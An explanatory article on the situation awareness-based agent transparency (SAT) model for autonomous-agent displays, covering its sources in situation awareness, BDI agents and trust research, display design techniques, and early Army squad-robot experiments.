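# The situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model and its three levels

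## Situation awareness, autonomous agents and trust in automation

The situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model is a guide to what an autonomous agent's display should show its operator. It sorts this information into three levels: what the agent is doing and aims to do, why, and what outcome it projects. An agent is software or a robot that perceives its surroundings, pursues goals and chooses actions with some independence. The operator is the person who supervises it, commands it or works alongside it. Chen, Procci and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida introduced the model in an April 2014 report, *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*.

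Chen and colleagues based the SAT model largely on earlier work. They took the idea of three levels from a theory of what pilots and other operators know about their situation. They also drew on an account of how to build rational agents and an account of why people trust machines.

### One operator, several machines

Armed forces would like fewer people to run more vehicles, ideally with one operator supervising several at once. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, Bhaskara (2017) explains that operators then have limited attention for vehicles with different capabilities and plans that keep changing. They may lose track of the situation, stop checking the agent's work, or slowly lose the skill to do the job themselves.

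Better automation does not obviously solve this problem and may make part of it worse. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describe an "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and to step in effectively when it fails. When an agent works well for a long time, its operator gets used to not monitoring it.

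Even an operator who is paying attention may find the agent hard to understand. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which operators doubted an agent's actions because they could not tell what state it was in or why it had acted. Such an operator can follow bad advice or reject good advice.

### Endsley's three levels

Mica Endsley, then at Texas Tech University, set out the theory of situation awareness (SA) at a 1993 conference and again in a 1995 article, the version Chen and colleagues cite. The conference chapter appeared in *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (1994), edited by Gilson, Garland and Koonce. Endsley defines SA as having three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future.

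At SA Level 1, a fighter pilot who sees three enemy aircraft perceives their positions, speeds and headings. At SA Level 2, the pilot understands that three aircraft this close together in this location probably have a certain objective. At SA Level 3, the pilot projects how they are likely to attack, and so gains time to choose a response.

Each level builds on the one below. A pilot who misses one of the aircraft will misread the formation and therefore make a bad forecast. Lower levels do not depend on higher ones, and Endsley notes that a novice may perceive everything an expert does and still fail to put it together.

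SA is also separate from the decision that follows it. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down a commercial airliner, killing everyone aboard. Drawing on reports of the accident, Endsley attributes the error to the crew's picture of the situation, not to their rule for hostile aircraft, which was to warn the aircraft off and fire if it ignored the warning. Identification signals were confusing, the crew lacked correct information about changes in the aircraft's altitude, and they took it to be hostile. If this reading is right, the airliner might have been saved by better information but not by better rules.

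Endsley already saw in this chapter that automation would not remove the need for SA, because people still have to oversee the system. Those who no longer handle the information themselves are less likely to keep up with it.

The terms "SA level" and "SAT level" are easy to confuse. An SA level describes what a person knows, while a SAT level describes what an interface shows. An interface can show a good forecast that the operator never takes in, so researchers have to test experimentally whether showing information at a given SAT level produces the corresponding level of SA.

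### Measuring what an operator knows

The best-known test is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter stops a simulation partway through the task, asks the operator about the situation at that moment, such as where a vehicle is or what it will do next, and compares the answers with what was true in the simulation. This measures knowledge more directly than asking operators how aware they feel, since an operator who has missed an aircraft does not know they missed it.

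Stopping a task to question the operator might disturb the task. In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley presented two studies of the technique's validity and intrusiveness and concluded that the questions did not intrude on normal behaviour. Lloyd Hitchcock, who worked on air traffic control and spoke at the 1993 conference, raised a different objection. He pointed out that scoring an operator's picture of the world against the experimenter's assumes that the experimenter's picture is correct and contains the things that matter.

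That second objection matters in practice. Endsley herself says that the relevant elements differ from one kind of work to another, so researchers must write new questions for each task. A score of 70 per cent may therefore mean different things in different experiments. And if a display shows the agent's reasons, people using it will almost inevitably do better on questions about those reasons, though they may do no better on questions about the surrounding terrain.

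Once the scores are in, researchers want to know how much of a difference the display made. Many report eta squared:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

Here *SS* stands for "sum of squares", a measure of variation. The bottom line adds up the squared distance of every score from the overall average. The top line counts only the part of that variation that goes with the experimental condition, such as which display a participant used. An eta squared of .06 means that the condition accounts for about 6% of the variance in the scores. The other 94% comes from differences between people, from other features of the experiment and from chance. (A common variant, partial eta squared, leaves variance due to other factors in the experiment out of the bottom line, so it is never smaller than the plain version and can be a good deal larger.)

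Eta squared measures effect size, not statistical significance. With enough participants, even a very small effect can be significant. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a report on nuclear plant operation, describes the SA effects in one SAT experiment as small but gives them as 0.6–0.7. Values that large would mean the display explained most of the variance, so the intended values are presumably .06–.07.

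### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Endsley's theory concerns the person. For the agent, Chen and colleagues drew on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) framework, a way of designing software agents. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) defines beliefs as what the agent knows, desires as what it wants to bring about, and intentions as the desires it is currently acting on. These psychological words are used in a modest technical sense, in which a "belief" can be a variable or a database entry.

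In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) use an air traffic system to explain why a program would need beliefs, desires and intentions. The system must estimate when aircraft will arrive, put them in order, instruct the pilots and check that they comply.

The system needs beliefs because it cannot sense everything at once. It receives wind readings from some aircraft, at some places and times, and has to keep a running estimate of the rest. These beliefs can be wrong, which is one reason Rao and Georgeff distinguish them from knowledge.

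The agent needs desires because it has several objectives, which may conflict. For example, controllers might ask it to land one flight at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while getting as many aircraft as possible onto the runway, and it may not be able to do all three.

The case for intentions is less obvious, because a system with beliefs and desires could in principle work out the best action afresh at every moment, as classical decision theory prescribes. But the wind may change during the calculation, and the calculation takes time away from landing aircraft. An ordinary computer program, at the other extreme, runs its chosen procedure to the end, even if the procedure has stopped making sense. Rao and Georgeff instead have the system store its chosen course of action, which they call an intention, and reconsider it only when something significant changes.

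They also describe the same structure as a decision tree in which some branches depend on chance and others on the agent's choice. The probabilities on the chance branches become the agent's beliefs, the payoffs at the ends of the paths become its desires, and the paths that a decision rule selects, such as maximizing expected payoff, become its intentions.

Agents can differ in how readily they give up an intention. Rao and Georgeff distinguish a "blindly committed" agent, which refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments, from a "single-minded" agent, which drops a commitment when its beliefs change, and an "open-minded" agent, which also drops it when its desires change. An operator who learns that the bridge ahead is out would want to know which kind of agent is driving, to predict whether it will change its route.

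BDI agents are useful to display designers because they already keep separate records of their beliefs, desires and intentions. Archibald and colleagues chose such agents partly because these records are easy to log. However, the records may lack information the operator needs. In the agent language the team used, the program discarded an intention in the same way whether it had succeeded or failed, so a person looking at the agent's state could not tell which had happened. The team had to add labels for pending, active, successful and failed tasks. Designers have more to add when an agent does not have separate beliefs and intentions.

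### Trust, and when it is the right amount

The third ingredient is the operator's trust in the agent. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. This attitude usually goes together with reliance, which is a behaviour. But an operator may trust the automation and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or the effort of doing so outweighs the benefit.

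Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose, the "3Ps". Performance is what the automation does, including its reliability so far. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended. Chen and colleagues illustrate all three with an unmanned vehicle. Its purpose might be to detect threats along a route. Its process determines whether it only watches an area or identifies threats within a certain distance. It might perform unreliably on some terrain but mark threats well with a laser.

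People infer a system's performance, process and purpose (the 3Ps) from one another. Years of good performance suggest a sound process, and knowing what the designers intended suggests how the system probably works. Lee and See consider trust based on only one of these fragile, which is a reason to show more than a reliability figure. In 2012, Lee proposed that an interface should show the 3Ps and their history, simplified so that they don't overwhelm the operator.

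Lee and See use "purpose" to mean the designer's intent, which stays fixed, whereas the example from Chen and colleagues concerns the vehicle's *current* purpose, which may change from one mission to the next. An operator could know either without knowing the other.

Trust can be too high as well as too low. The usual terms for the resulting failures, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that the operator fails to monitor it or makes biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, and false alarms are a common cause. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost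 much of their benefit.

Calibrated trust matches what the automation can actually do. Lee and See add that trust has good *resolution* if it changes appreciably when capability does. If an operator is about equally confident in an agent that is right 95% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time, that trust has poor resolution. Trust has good *specificity* if it attaches to the right function at the right moment, so that the operator trusts the vehicle's laser but doubts its steering in mud. A more informative display should therefore sometimes *reduce* trust, as Chen and colleagues say explicitly. An operator who better understands an unreliable agent ought to trust it less.

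For experiments, Chen and colleagues sort operators' responses to the agent's advice into outcomes they can count. Accepting correct advice is proper use, and overriding it is disuse. Accepting wrong advice is misuse. Overriding wrong advice with a correct choice is proper rejection, which they call "proper disuse". If the operator overrides wrong advice but makes another wrong choice, they count it as an error.

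These counts are useful, but they measure trust less precisely than their labels imply. Chen and colleagues count every acceptance of wrong advice as overtrust. But someone who knows that an agent is right nine times in ten, and cannot tell when it is wrong, may have perfectly calibrated trust and still accept bad advice. Judging calibration reliably requires looking at many decisions and at what the operator could have known when making them.

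### Two opposite meanings of "transparent"

Engineers use the word "transparent" in two senses that call for opposite designs. It can mean that people don't notice the thing at all, as with a clean window, or that they can see how it works, as with a watch whose glass back shows the gears.

In the first, "seeing-through" sense, the machine should be so unobtrusive that the person seems to deal directly with the task. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (Alonso and de la Puente, 2018) gives the examples of a wearable robot that follows the wearer's movements without perceptible resistance and a remotely controlled robot whose operator seems to touch the distant object. Signal delays spoil the effect. In the second, "seeing-into" sense, the machine should be conspicuous, so that the operator can observe what it is doing and why, and predict what it will do next.

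Confusing the two senses of transparency can be dangerous. Skraaning and colleagues discuss the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic flight-control function MCAS was involved in two fatal crashes. They cite emails between the developers and the regulator as evidence that the developers meant MCAS to be transparent in the seeing-through sense, running in the background without the pilots noticing. That may be a reasonable aim for automation that cannot fail, but pilots who have to deal with a failure need to see into the automation.

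The SAT model concerns only seeing-into transparency. Chen and colleagues define agent transparency as how well an interface lets an operator comprehend the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Skraaning and colleagues prefer to call this "apparency", a term they credit to Sheridan and Verplank in 1978, but they use "seeing-into transparency" through most of their report.

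## The 2014 Army report and its three levels

In their 2014 report, Chen and colleagues set out the model and drew on earlier research, rather than an experiment of their own, to suggest how a display could follow it. They also sketched displays for two projects then under way: the Autonomous Squad Member (ASM), a small supply-carrying robot that accompanies an infantry squad, and IMPACT, in which one operator directs several unmanned vehicles.

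### Who paid for it

The Autonomy Research Pilot Initiative, a programme of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, funded the report and both projects. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *cost saving advancements in autonomous technology*, the Pentagon chose seven proposals from more than 50 and expected to spend about $45 million on them over three years. McNally (2016), in *Autonomy researchers discuss future recommendations*, explains that the programme's managers wanted ideas from scientists in the military's own laboratories and wanted the services to work together. The Army Research Laboratory took part in six of the projects.

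Cronk (2013), in *Cost-saving Pilot Programs to Support Warfighter Autonomy*, gives the programme's goals as more capable systems, lower costs and a lighter mental load on operators and supervisors. The last goal is in some tension with the SAT model, under which designers put more information on the screen.

Bornstein (2015) lists calibrated trust as a research goal in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, a briefing for industry. Bornstein also says that the ASM team was developing ways for soldiers to understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning, the same four things that Chen and colleagues name in their definition of transparency.

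### A quality of the interface

Chen and colleagues define transparency as a "descriptive quality of an interface", so it belongs to the display rather than the operator. Other writers are less strict, such as Bhaskara, who writes that transparency refers to an operator's awareness of the agent's behaviour, reliability and intention.

If transparency is defined as a property of the display, experimenters can test whether it improves situation awareness. They can change the display and measure what operators know, and they may find that the change had no effect. Defining transparency as awareness itself would make the claim that it improves situation awareness nearly true by definition.

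The separation is not complete, though, because an interface meets the definition only if it lets an operator comprehend the agent. A screen full of accurate but unreadable data would fail. So checking a display's contents isn't enough to establish that it is transparent, and someone also has to test it with operators.

### What goes at each level

In the slides *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Chen (2021) reduces the three levels to three questions. The first is what is happening now and what the agent's goal is, the second is what its reasons are, and the third is what is likely to result.

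The lists in the 2014 report are much longer. The table below illustrates them with an invented example, in which a robot is carrying water and batteries to a squad's rally point. Its planned route follows a valley track. Partway there, it proposes a detour along a ridge road, and the squad leader has to approve or override the change. The middle column combines the items from Chen and colleagues' description of the model with those from their advice to designers. The right-hand column applies these items to the invented example.

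| SAT level | Information at this level | What the robot's display might read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current goal, status, progress and performance; its intentions and planning process; the actions it proposes | "Taking supplies to rally point. 40% of route complete. Battery 70%. Proposed change: leave valley track, take ridge road." |
| 2 | The agent's reasoning; the constraints and affordances it weighed (environmental, situational or in the vehicle itself); resource limits, feasibility, risk, trade-offs between alternatives and past performance | "Rough ground on valley track may overheat motor. Ridge road is firm, with clear line of sight. It is 1 km longer but carries less risk of breakdown." |
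| 3 | Predicted consequences; likelihood of success or failure; uncertainty about the projections; limitations such as reliability, likelihood of error and past performance | "Expected arrival 14:20–14:35. Battery on arrival about 35%. Chance of arriving about 9 in 10. Road report is 12 hours old." |

An affordance, in the sketch of the ASM display, is the opposite of a hazard: something about the situation that helps the robot, like the clear line of sight on the ridge. (Past performance really does appear at both Level 2 and Level 3, one of several overlaps in the lists.)

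Each level gives the squad leader a different way to catch a mistake. If the leader moved the rally point ten minutes ago and the display still shows the old one, the leader can see the error immediately at Level 1 and no longer needs to consider the robot's reasons. Chen and colleagues similarly say that IMPACT operators should be able to compare the status on the screen with what they know to be true.

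Level 2 helps when the leader knows something the robot does not. For example, if army engineers levelled the valley track this morning, the detour is no longer needed. Level 3 lets the leader judge whether the plan is good enough. A 14:35 arrival is fine if the squad has water until 15:00, but a serious problem if the water ran out an hour ago.

A design can satisfy Level 2 to varying degrees. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) gives the example of a phone navigation app that reports a slowdown ahead and suggests a faster road. The driver learns why the route changed but not how the app compared the routes. The robot's display has the same gap if it mentions the hot motor but leaves out the extra kilometre.

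### An operator may not need all three

Chen and colleagues borrowed Endsley's three levels, but they say transparency may not accumulate from one level to the next as situation awareness does. They call their levels "simply different aspects" of transparency. For example, an operator with little time might need only the proposed action (Level 1) and the projected outcome (Level 3).

A squad leader under fire could get by with this message and hear about the motor later: "Take ridge road. Expected arrival 14:20–14:35. Chance of arriving about 9 in 10."

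Four years later, Chen, Lakhmani, Stowers and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, put the point more strongly and wrote of "three independent levels". That goes too far if it means that any level can stand alone. Levels 2 and 3 both need at least some of Level 1, because someone who doesn't know what the robot proposes to do can't make sense of the reasons for it or use a forecast such as "about 9 in 10". The time-pressure example supports the narrower claim that an operator can use a forecast without the reasoning behind it.

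Even then, without Level 2, the leader who knows about the engineers' work on the valley track cannot see that the robot is avoiding a hazard that no longer exists. The detour may be pointless even if the forecast for the ridge road is accurate. Whether the seconds saved are worth that risk depends on the situation, and Chen and colleagues give no rule for deciding.

An experiment could at least measure the trade-off by comparing a full display with one that has Levels 1 and 3 but not 2. The displays that Cha and colleagues describe from the Army's ASM and IMPACT experiments add the levels in order, from Level 1 to Levels 1+2 to Levels 1+2+3. Those comparisons can show whether adding the next level helps, but not whether an operator could have skipped Level 2.

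### Drawing the detour

Written messages like those in the table take time to read, and much of the advice in the 2014 report is about replacing them with pictures. Most of the techniques come from other researchers.

The proposed ridge road would appear on a map as a dashed line and turn solid once the squad leader confirmed it. This convention comes from FLEX-IT, a prototype interface for controlling unmanned vehicles. It conveys much of the Level 1 information without text.

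For Level 2, the designer could add icons like those Chen and colleagues planned for the ASM. A hazard icon marks the rough ground on the valley track. A green eye on the ridge means nothing blocks the robot's view. A blue icon with a mobile-phone mast marks where the robot lacks information about signal strength and needs the operator to confirm that it will stay connected.

Suppose the squad has two robots and the agent has to choose one for the ridge road. Kilgore and Voshell, whose designs Chen and colleagues recommend, make a vehicle's icon larger the sooner it can arrive and more opaque the better it suits the job. A nearby robot that cannot climb the ridge would look large but faint, and a slower one with the right tracks would look smaller but solid. The leader could see at a glance why the agent had passed over the nearer robot.

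Kilgore and Voshell also suggest a way to display fuel. A grid of blocks represents a full tank. The fuel each part of the plan will use has its own colour, the reserve is grey, and a red line marks the level at which the robot must refuel. If the detour would take the fuel below that line, the blocks beneath it turn red.

At Level 3, wide margins around the projected path show that the robot may not follow it exactly. Chen and colleagues also recommend a colour-coded list of the information behind a plan, an idea they take from Rovira and colleagues. Green marks a fully reliable source, yellow marks a semi-reliable one (possibly the 12-hour-old road report), and red marks one whose reliability has deteriorated.

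These techniques can't all go on one screen, because some of them use the same visual feature for different things. Large icons stand for early arrival in one passage of the 2014 report and for overall suitability in another, while small icons stand for uncertainty in a third. A solid icon means a suitable vehicle in Kilgore and Voshell's design, but the plans for the ASM display list "more opacity" as a sign of uncertainty. The later ASM and IMPACT displays that Cha and colleagues describe instead make uncertain items fainter. A squad leader who sees a faint icon needs to know whether the robot is unsuitable or the agent is unsure about it.

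Cha and colleagues also collected newer techniques, including one that suits the detour particularly well. Shaikh and Goodrich built interfaces that let a user choose how much a robot's route should favour speed, stealth and safety. One version has three sliders whose values always add up to 100. In another, the user mixes red, green and blue on a palette. With either, the leader could shift weight from safety to speed and watch the proposed route change. Participants in a preference study found the palette the most appealing and easiest to use, although this doesn't show whether they chose better routes with it.

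For resource limits, Cha and colleagues cite a drone display by Fuchs and colleagues. A yellow line means the drone has enough power to reach its next waypoint but not to get back to base, and a red line means it cannot reach the waypoint. This is more useful than a battery percentage because the operator doesn't have to work out how far 30% will go.

This variety makes the model harder to test. The SAT model specifies what information to show, and Cha and colleagues consider the choice of visualization equally important. If operators do badly with a Level 3 display, the forecast may not have helped them, or the designer may have presented it badly. Researchers who test only one version of the display cannot determine which explanation is right.

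### Showing uncertainty

Uncertainty is the hardest item to draw, because people misread probabilities. Chen and colleagues give the example of a rise from 0.95 to 0.99, which looks slight. It looks quite different as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The odds of success rise roughly fivefold, from 19 to 1 up to 99 to 1. The supply robot would fail on one trip in 100 instead of one in 20.

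The 2014 Army report recommends using ranges or confidence limits instead of bare probabilities, preferring graphics to numbers, describing military outcomes as chances of success instead of failure, and training operators, especially for extreme values. It acknowledges that the literature is "anything but clear" about the best method. The report also includes "probabilities of success with a confidence interval" in the information to show at Level 3, so its advice does not rule out numbers altogether.

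The advice about success and failure probably nudges operators towards caution. Chen and colleagues base it partly on research into loss aversion, including Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. People tend to gamble to avoid a certain loss, but choose the safe option when they see the same decision in terms of gains. "9 in 10 to arrive" and "1 in 10 to get stuck" describe the same ridge road, but may lead the squad leader to different choices. An army may want operators to be cautious, but encouraging caution is a different aim from helping them see the agent's abilities accurately.

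Some experimental evidence supports the use of graphics. Chen and colleagues cite a study of automated air traffic control by Bass and colleagues, who used colours and symbols to show the uncertainty around an aircraft's speed and heading. This worked better than giving the system's estimate as a probability or giving the estimate with the logic behind it. Adding the projected path to the display did not significantly improve accuracy. More information about an agent's reasoning or projections may therefore add little once the operator can see what is uncertain.

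Cha and colleagues report a similar result from Finger and Bisantz, who asked people to decide whether an icon was a dove (friendly) or a skull and crossbones (hostile). The experimenters degraded the icons to represent uncertainty. People who saw only the degraded icons identified them better than people who also saw a numerical probability. In both studies the operator judged one thing at a time, a narrow task, so neither settles how to draw a whole route with several problems.

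### From a clearer display to better performance

Chen and colleagues expect the right information on the display to make the agent more transparent, which helps the operator calibrate trust. Calibrated trust should then lead to better decisions about when to use the agent (the "automation usage decision"), and those decisions should improve performance.

Any step between the display and the mission's outcome could fail. The squad leader might not look at the display. They might understand that the robot is unreliable on mud but keep trusting it out of habit. They might doubt the detour but approve it because they have no time to plan another route. They might make an excellent decision that has no effect on the mission because the squad turns out not to need the water. An experiment that measures only the display and the final performance will not show which of these happened.

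Information can also improve a decision without changing trust. The leader who knows about the engineers' work can correct that one fact, reject the detour and still trust the robot as much as before. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe a similar case in their 2018 paper, in which an agent's plan takes account of three constraints and an operator with separate intelligence tells it to ignore one of them. The paper presents the SAT model as a guide to joint decision making as well as to trust. So if a transparent display improves performance, trust may not be the reason.

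The 2014 report also recommends that operators be able to change an agent's assumptions and compare several solutions in a "what if" mode. The three levels don't include these controls, because they cover only what the agent shows.

### Five ways to respond to advice

To measure the usage decision, Chen and colleagues label each of the five possible outcomes of advice in four ways: how the operator used the automation, the trust this implies, the matching term from signal detection theory (which describes how well people tell a real signal from noise), and whether complying was appropriate. The last two columns add invented counts for two operators, A and B, who each receive 100 recommendations, 80 of them right.

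| Agent's advice and operator's response | Use | Trust | Signal detection | Compliance | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right; accepts | Proper use | Calibrated trust | Hit | Appropriate compliance | 80 | 72 |
| Right; overrides and adjusts incorrectly | Disuse | Distrust | Miss | Inappropriate noncompliance | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong; overrides and adjusts correctly | Proper disuse | Calibrated trust | Correct rejection | Appropriate noncompliance | 0 | 15 |
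| Wrong; accepts | Misuse | Overtrust | False alarm | Inappropriate compliance | 20 | 3 |
| Wrong; overrides and adjusts incorrectly | Error | Error | Error | Erroneous noncompliance | 0 | 2 |

Operator A accepts every recommendation and makes 80 correct decisions. Operator B makes 87, 72 by accepting right advice and 15 by correctly overriding wrong advice. B rejects eight good recommendations but gains more by catching bad ones.

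B's advantage depends on knowing which recommendations to reject. Suppose a third operator knows only that the agent is right 80% of the time, and therefore overrides 20 recommendations at random. On average, 16 of those will have been right. Even if this operator finds the correct alternative for the other four, the total is only 68, made up of 64 right recommendations accepted and four wrong ones corrected. An overall reliability figure is little help because the operator needs some sign that a particular recommendation is doubtful, such as an outdated road report at Level 3 or a mistaken reason at Level 2.

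A formula shows when overriding pays. Let *r* be the share of the agent's advice that is right, *a* the share of right advice that the operator accepts, and *c* the share of wrong advice that the operator correctly overrides. The share of correct decisions is then:

$$ra + (1-r)c$$

Operator B's score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.87, or 87 out of 100. If the agent improves until it is right 95% of the time and B keeps the same habits, B will score about 89, while A will score 95 by accepting everything. The two operators score the same when the agent is right about 88% of the time. Above that, B loses more by rejecting good advice than B gains by catching bad advice. A calibrated operator would notice the improvement and override the agent less often.

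The formula weights all mistakes equally, as does a simple count of the table's rows. But a needless trip along the valley track might waste ten minutes, while a wrongly approved trip might lead to the loss of the robot. A sensible squad leader might accept a few more needless overrides to prevent one such loss, and would have worse totals as a result.

Chen and colleagues also separate compliance from reliance, a distinction they call "somewhat novel". Reliance is higher when the operator consults fewer other sources, and compliance is higher when the operator follows the agent's advice more often. A leader who looks only at the robot's display and then usually rejects its plan has high reliance and low compliance. One who checks the map, the radio and the latest intelligence before agreeing with the robot has low reliance and high compliance. The table records only compliance, so this second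 leader would look the same in it as one who approves every detour without checking anything.

### When trust should fall

Chen and colleagues expect a clearer display to produce low trust in an unreliable agent, moderate trust in a somewhat reliable one and high trust in a perfect one. A clearer display should therefore sometimes lower trust. For example, if it shows that the robot's last five predicted arrival times on muddy roads were all wrong, the squad leader should trust the sixth less.

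A good experiment on trust therefore has to vary the agent's reliability as well as its display, because a display that increases trust is helpful when the agent is nearly always right but worrying when the agent is poor. A trust rating means little unless the experimenter also reports how much trust the agent deserved.

Later writers have sometimes overlooked this. Bhaskara says the model predicts improvements in both operators' subjective trust and its calibration. Chen herself, summarizing the research in 2021, reported that trust tends to increase with transparency and that Level 3 information may lead to overtrust in an unreliable agent, which a transparent display is meant to prevent.

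Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues argue that operators may trust a less reliable agent more if it reveals when it is uncertain, because they learn that it can identify when it may be wrong. The squad leader might then doubt the robot's arrival times but trust its warnings about them. Both attitudes could be correct, but a questionnaire with only the question "How much do you trust the robot?" would not separate them.

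### What remained to be tested

The evidence in the 2014 report supports only parts of the model. Neyedli and colleagues had found that people relied on an automated system more appropriately when the interface showed how reliable the system was. Rovira and colleagues had found that information about the reliability of each factor behind a plan reduced the harm from imperfect automation when the task was demanding. Neither result shows that the information should be divided into three levels, or that an operator who has one level benefits from the next.

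Chen and colleagues call for experiments that compare transparent displays, to produce guidelines for designers, and for studies of how transparency affects workload. They also want tests in several domains, because what helps a squad leader may not help someone supervising ships or aircraft.

The 2014 Army report predicts that workload will increase as the display gives the operator more to read and process, but it also offers two ways to limit the increase. Combining several items in one graphic could make them quicker to take in. Level 3 could also save work, because the agent does calculations the operator would otherwise have to do. A squad leader with only Level 1 has less to read, but has to estimate the arrival time and the remaining battery unaided, or approve the detour without knowing either.

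## Experiments with a robot that accompanies an infantry squad

The Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida tested the SAT model in three simulation experiments with the Autonomous Squad Member (ASM), the supply robot whose display Chen and colleagues had sketched in 2014. In the first, people understood the robot about equally well with every display. In the second, they understood it better and trusted it more when the display showed predicted outcomes along with goals and reasons. In the third, the robot sometimes made mistakes, which affected people's trust more than the display did.

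### How the robot chooses what to do

Keeping up with a squad on foot is harder than following a route, because soldiers react to danger in seconds and don't stop to update the robot. *Goal Reasoning for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Gillespie, Molineaux and colleagues, 2015) describes software that lets the robot work out what is happening without being told.

Suppose a soldier shouts "Enemy sniper." The software first matches the words against a small military grammar and turns them into the facts that there is a person, who holds a sniper rifle and is not on the robot's team. It then searches for an explanation that fits everything the robot has observed. If the robot has already detected someone nearby with a sniper rifle, the software concludes that this is the person the soldier means. The software also infers what each squad member is doing.

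Next, the software compares the squad's actions with a library of known plans, each stored with its goal, and picks the closest match. The robot can therefore guess the squad's goal even if it has missed or misread some of the actions. Finally, it chooses a compatible goal of its own and plans how to reach it.

A mistake at any of these steps affects the final result. A robot that misidentifies what the squad is doing may make a sensible plan for the wrong goal, and a soldier who sees only the plan will find it baffling.

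The robot also has to choose between competing motives, which Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues call "motivators" in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*. It has to accomplish the current mission but remain able to carry out later ones. It ranks these motives using its surroundings, the results of its past actions, its remaining resources and its information about the squad. Then it selects an action, such as moving forward, going around an obstacle or seeking cover, and predicts what resources the action will use. If time is the priority, the robot might drive straight over rough ground, but if its motor is failing, it might take a slower road.

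The experiments tested how well people understood displays about such a robot, not how well the software worked. In the first, the robot was a small icon moving along a path the researchers had fixed in advance.

### Three displays and 45 students

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 45 college students, with an average age of 21, to three displays, 15 to each. The students watched the robot cross a map in six scenarios and answered eight questions about it three times per scenario.

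The simplest display had four icons for the robot's perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications, each green, yellow or red. Another display added coloured zones to the map. Red zones meant possible shelling, radio jamming or difficult terrain, and green ones meant friendly fire support, clear communications or smooth ground. This is a limited version of SAT Level 2, since the zones show factors a robot might have to consider but not how it considered them. The fullest display added a second set of icons for the resources the robot expected to have left at the end, and used opacity to mark uncertain zones.

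| Average result | Status only | Status and zones | Status, zones, projections and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the four questions used to compare all groups | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| Score on "Why were the resources reduced?" | 31% | 86% | 79% |
| Trust before the task (scale of 11 to 77) | 54.6 | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| Trust after the task | 52.7 | 60.7 | 60.1 |
| Workload | 38.1 | 37.2 | 41.4 |
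| Usability (scale of 0 to 100) | 66.5 | 78.4 | 70.4 |

The large difference on "Why were the resources reduced?" means less than its size suggests, because students with the status-only display could not see the zones and the correct answer for them was "I don't know." Boyce and colleagues considered such questions unfair and excluded them when comparing all three groups.

The groups differed significantly on the four remaining questions taken together (p = .014, meaning that if the displays had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time), but no two groups differed significantly on any single question. Boyce and colleagues count this as partial support for their prediction that situation awareness would rise with each added level. That reading is generous, because the group with the fullest display had the lowest average. They also found almost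 no sign of a difference between the two fuller displays on six questions (p = .978).

The experiment was also unlikely to detect any benefit from projections, because none of the eight questions was about what would happen next. The students had little reason to look at the projected resources, and apparently they didn't. When asked which parts of the display they used or found useful, 12 of the 15 students with the fullest display named the current status icons, but none named the predicted status icons or the uncertainty marks. Only three named the zones, compared with 11 of the 15 students whose display went no further than the zones. Boyce and colleagues suggest that people with a lot of information relied on the most basic parts of it.

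Trust followed a similar pattern, rising by about 3.5 points among students who saw status and zones and falling slightly in the other two groups. The difference in change was just significant (p = .045), but again no two groups differed reliably, and a different trust questionnaire showed no significant difference (p = .677). Students with the fullest display ended up trusting the robot more than those with the simplest, but they had also trusted it more before seeing it in action.

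*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Operator Trust* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), a short conference paper by the same team, states that participants who received more transparency information reported higher trust, and that the display was effective for "appropriate trust calibration". The full report doesn't support either claim very well. Trust did not rise steadily with information, and the researchers did not vary the robot's reliability, so the ratings can't show whether participants adjusted their trust to match it.

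Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2015) stated more directly in *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction With An Autonomous Robotic Agent* that adding transparency information did not support situation awareness. Their paper has the same four authors and also compares three levels of information, so it probably describes the same experiment.

These results are at most weak evidence against the SAT model. With 15 people in each group, a comparison between two groups will often miss a difference smaller than about one standard deviation (roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average). Boyce and colleagues say the results are best treated as a pilot study, and suggest that each participant in future studies use every display, because comparing people with themselves removes much of the variation between people.

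### The "at a glance" display

After the early results, the researchers redesigned the display around an "at a glance" panel in its upper left corner. The panel has user-tested icons, one each for the robot's plan, the motive behind it and the predicted outcome. A soldier should be able to read it quickly and look up again.

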